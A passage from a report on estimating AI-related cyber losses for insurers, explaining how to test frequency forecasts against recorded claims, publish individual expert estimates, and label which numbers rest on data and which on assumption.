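The analyst should write down a prediction of how many events will be recorded next year before the claims arrive. With the estimate of 0.4 events a year and 50% reporting, there is an 83% chance of no recorded event, a 15% chance of one and a 2% chance of two or more. Two recorded events would therefore be a serious warning that the estimated rate was too low or that reporting had improved.

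A year with no events would prove little. A panel that expected four times as many events, with the same relative uncertainty, would still have given such a year a 51% chance, so the result would favour the lower estimate by only 1.6 to 1. More frequent events make a better test. If the insurer predicts 40 smaller data losses in a year and there are 80, chance is a very poor explanation for the difference.

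A predicted total can also be correct because errors cancel out, such as an overestimate of the number of attempts and an underestimate of their success rate. Predicting each factor separately would reveal these errors. Jackson and colleagues note that damage estimates often vary widely between sources, so forecasters must specify which record will be used to check the prediction, how a claim is defined and when claims will be counted.

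Publishing only the average can conceal disagreement among the experts. If five experts think AI will leave losses unchanged and five think it will multiply them by nine, the average is a factor of five, which none of them expects. The analyst should publish each expert's estimate, anonymously if necessary, along with the combined range. The individual estimates may show that a very wide range reflects two different views of how attacks work, and evidence could help to settle which is right.

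### Telling data from assumption

A reviewer should be able to trace every number to its source. Anterola and colleagues list the source for each main quantity in their cyber model and say the evidence is strongest for total cyber harm and weakest for how well access restrictions work. Xu and colleagues sort their evidence into four tiers: published standards, documented incidents, economic proxies such as wages, and scenarios invented where no direct evidence exists.

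These labels are helpful but can make a number look better supported than it is. A documented $460 million trading error proves that such a loss can happen, but using it to set the size of a typical loss is still an assumption, even if an expert approves it. In Xu and colleagues' audit of 300 agent logs, the reviewer saw the suggested labels first and accepted 295 of them unchanged. SaferAI's reviewers also started from a finished baseline, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn them towards its values.

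For any number in the model, the reviewer can ask which records would have changed it, and by how much. In the insurer's example, one recorded event would have raised the frequency from 0.4 to 0.6, so the frequency depends partly on the record. A claim from those two years would have changed the $1 billion maximum only if it had exceeded that amount. The analyst should mark the maximum as an assumption, even if the curve below it comes from thousands of claims.
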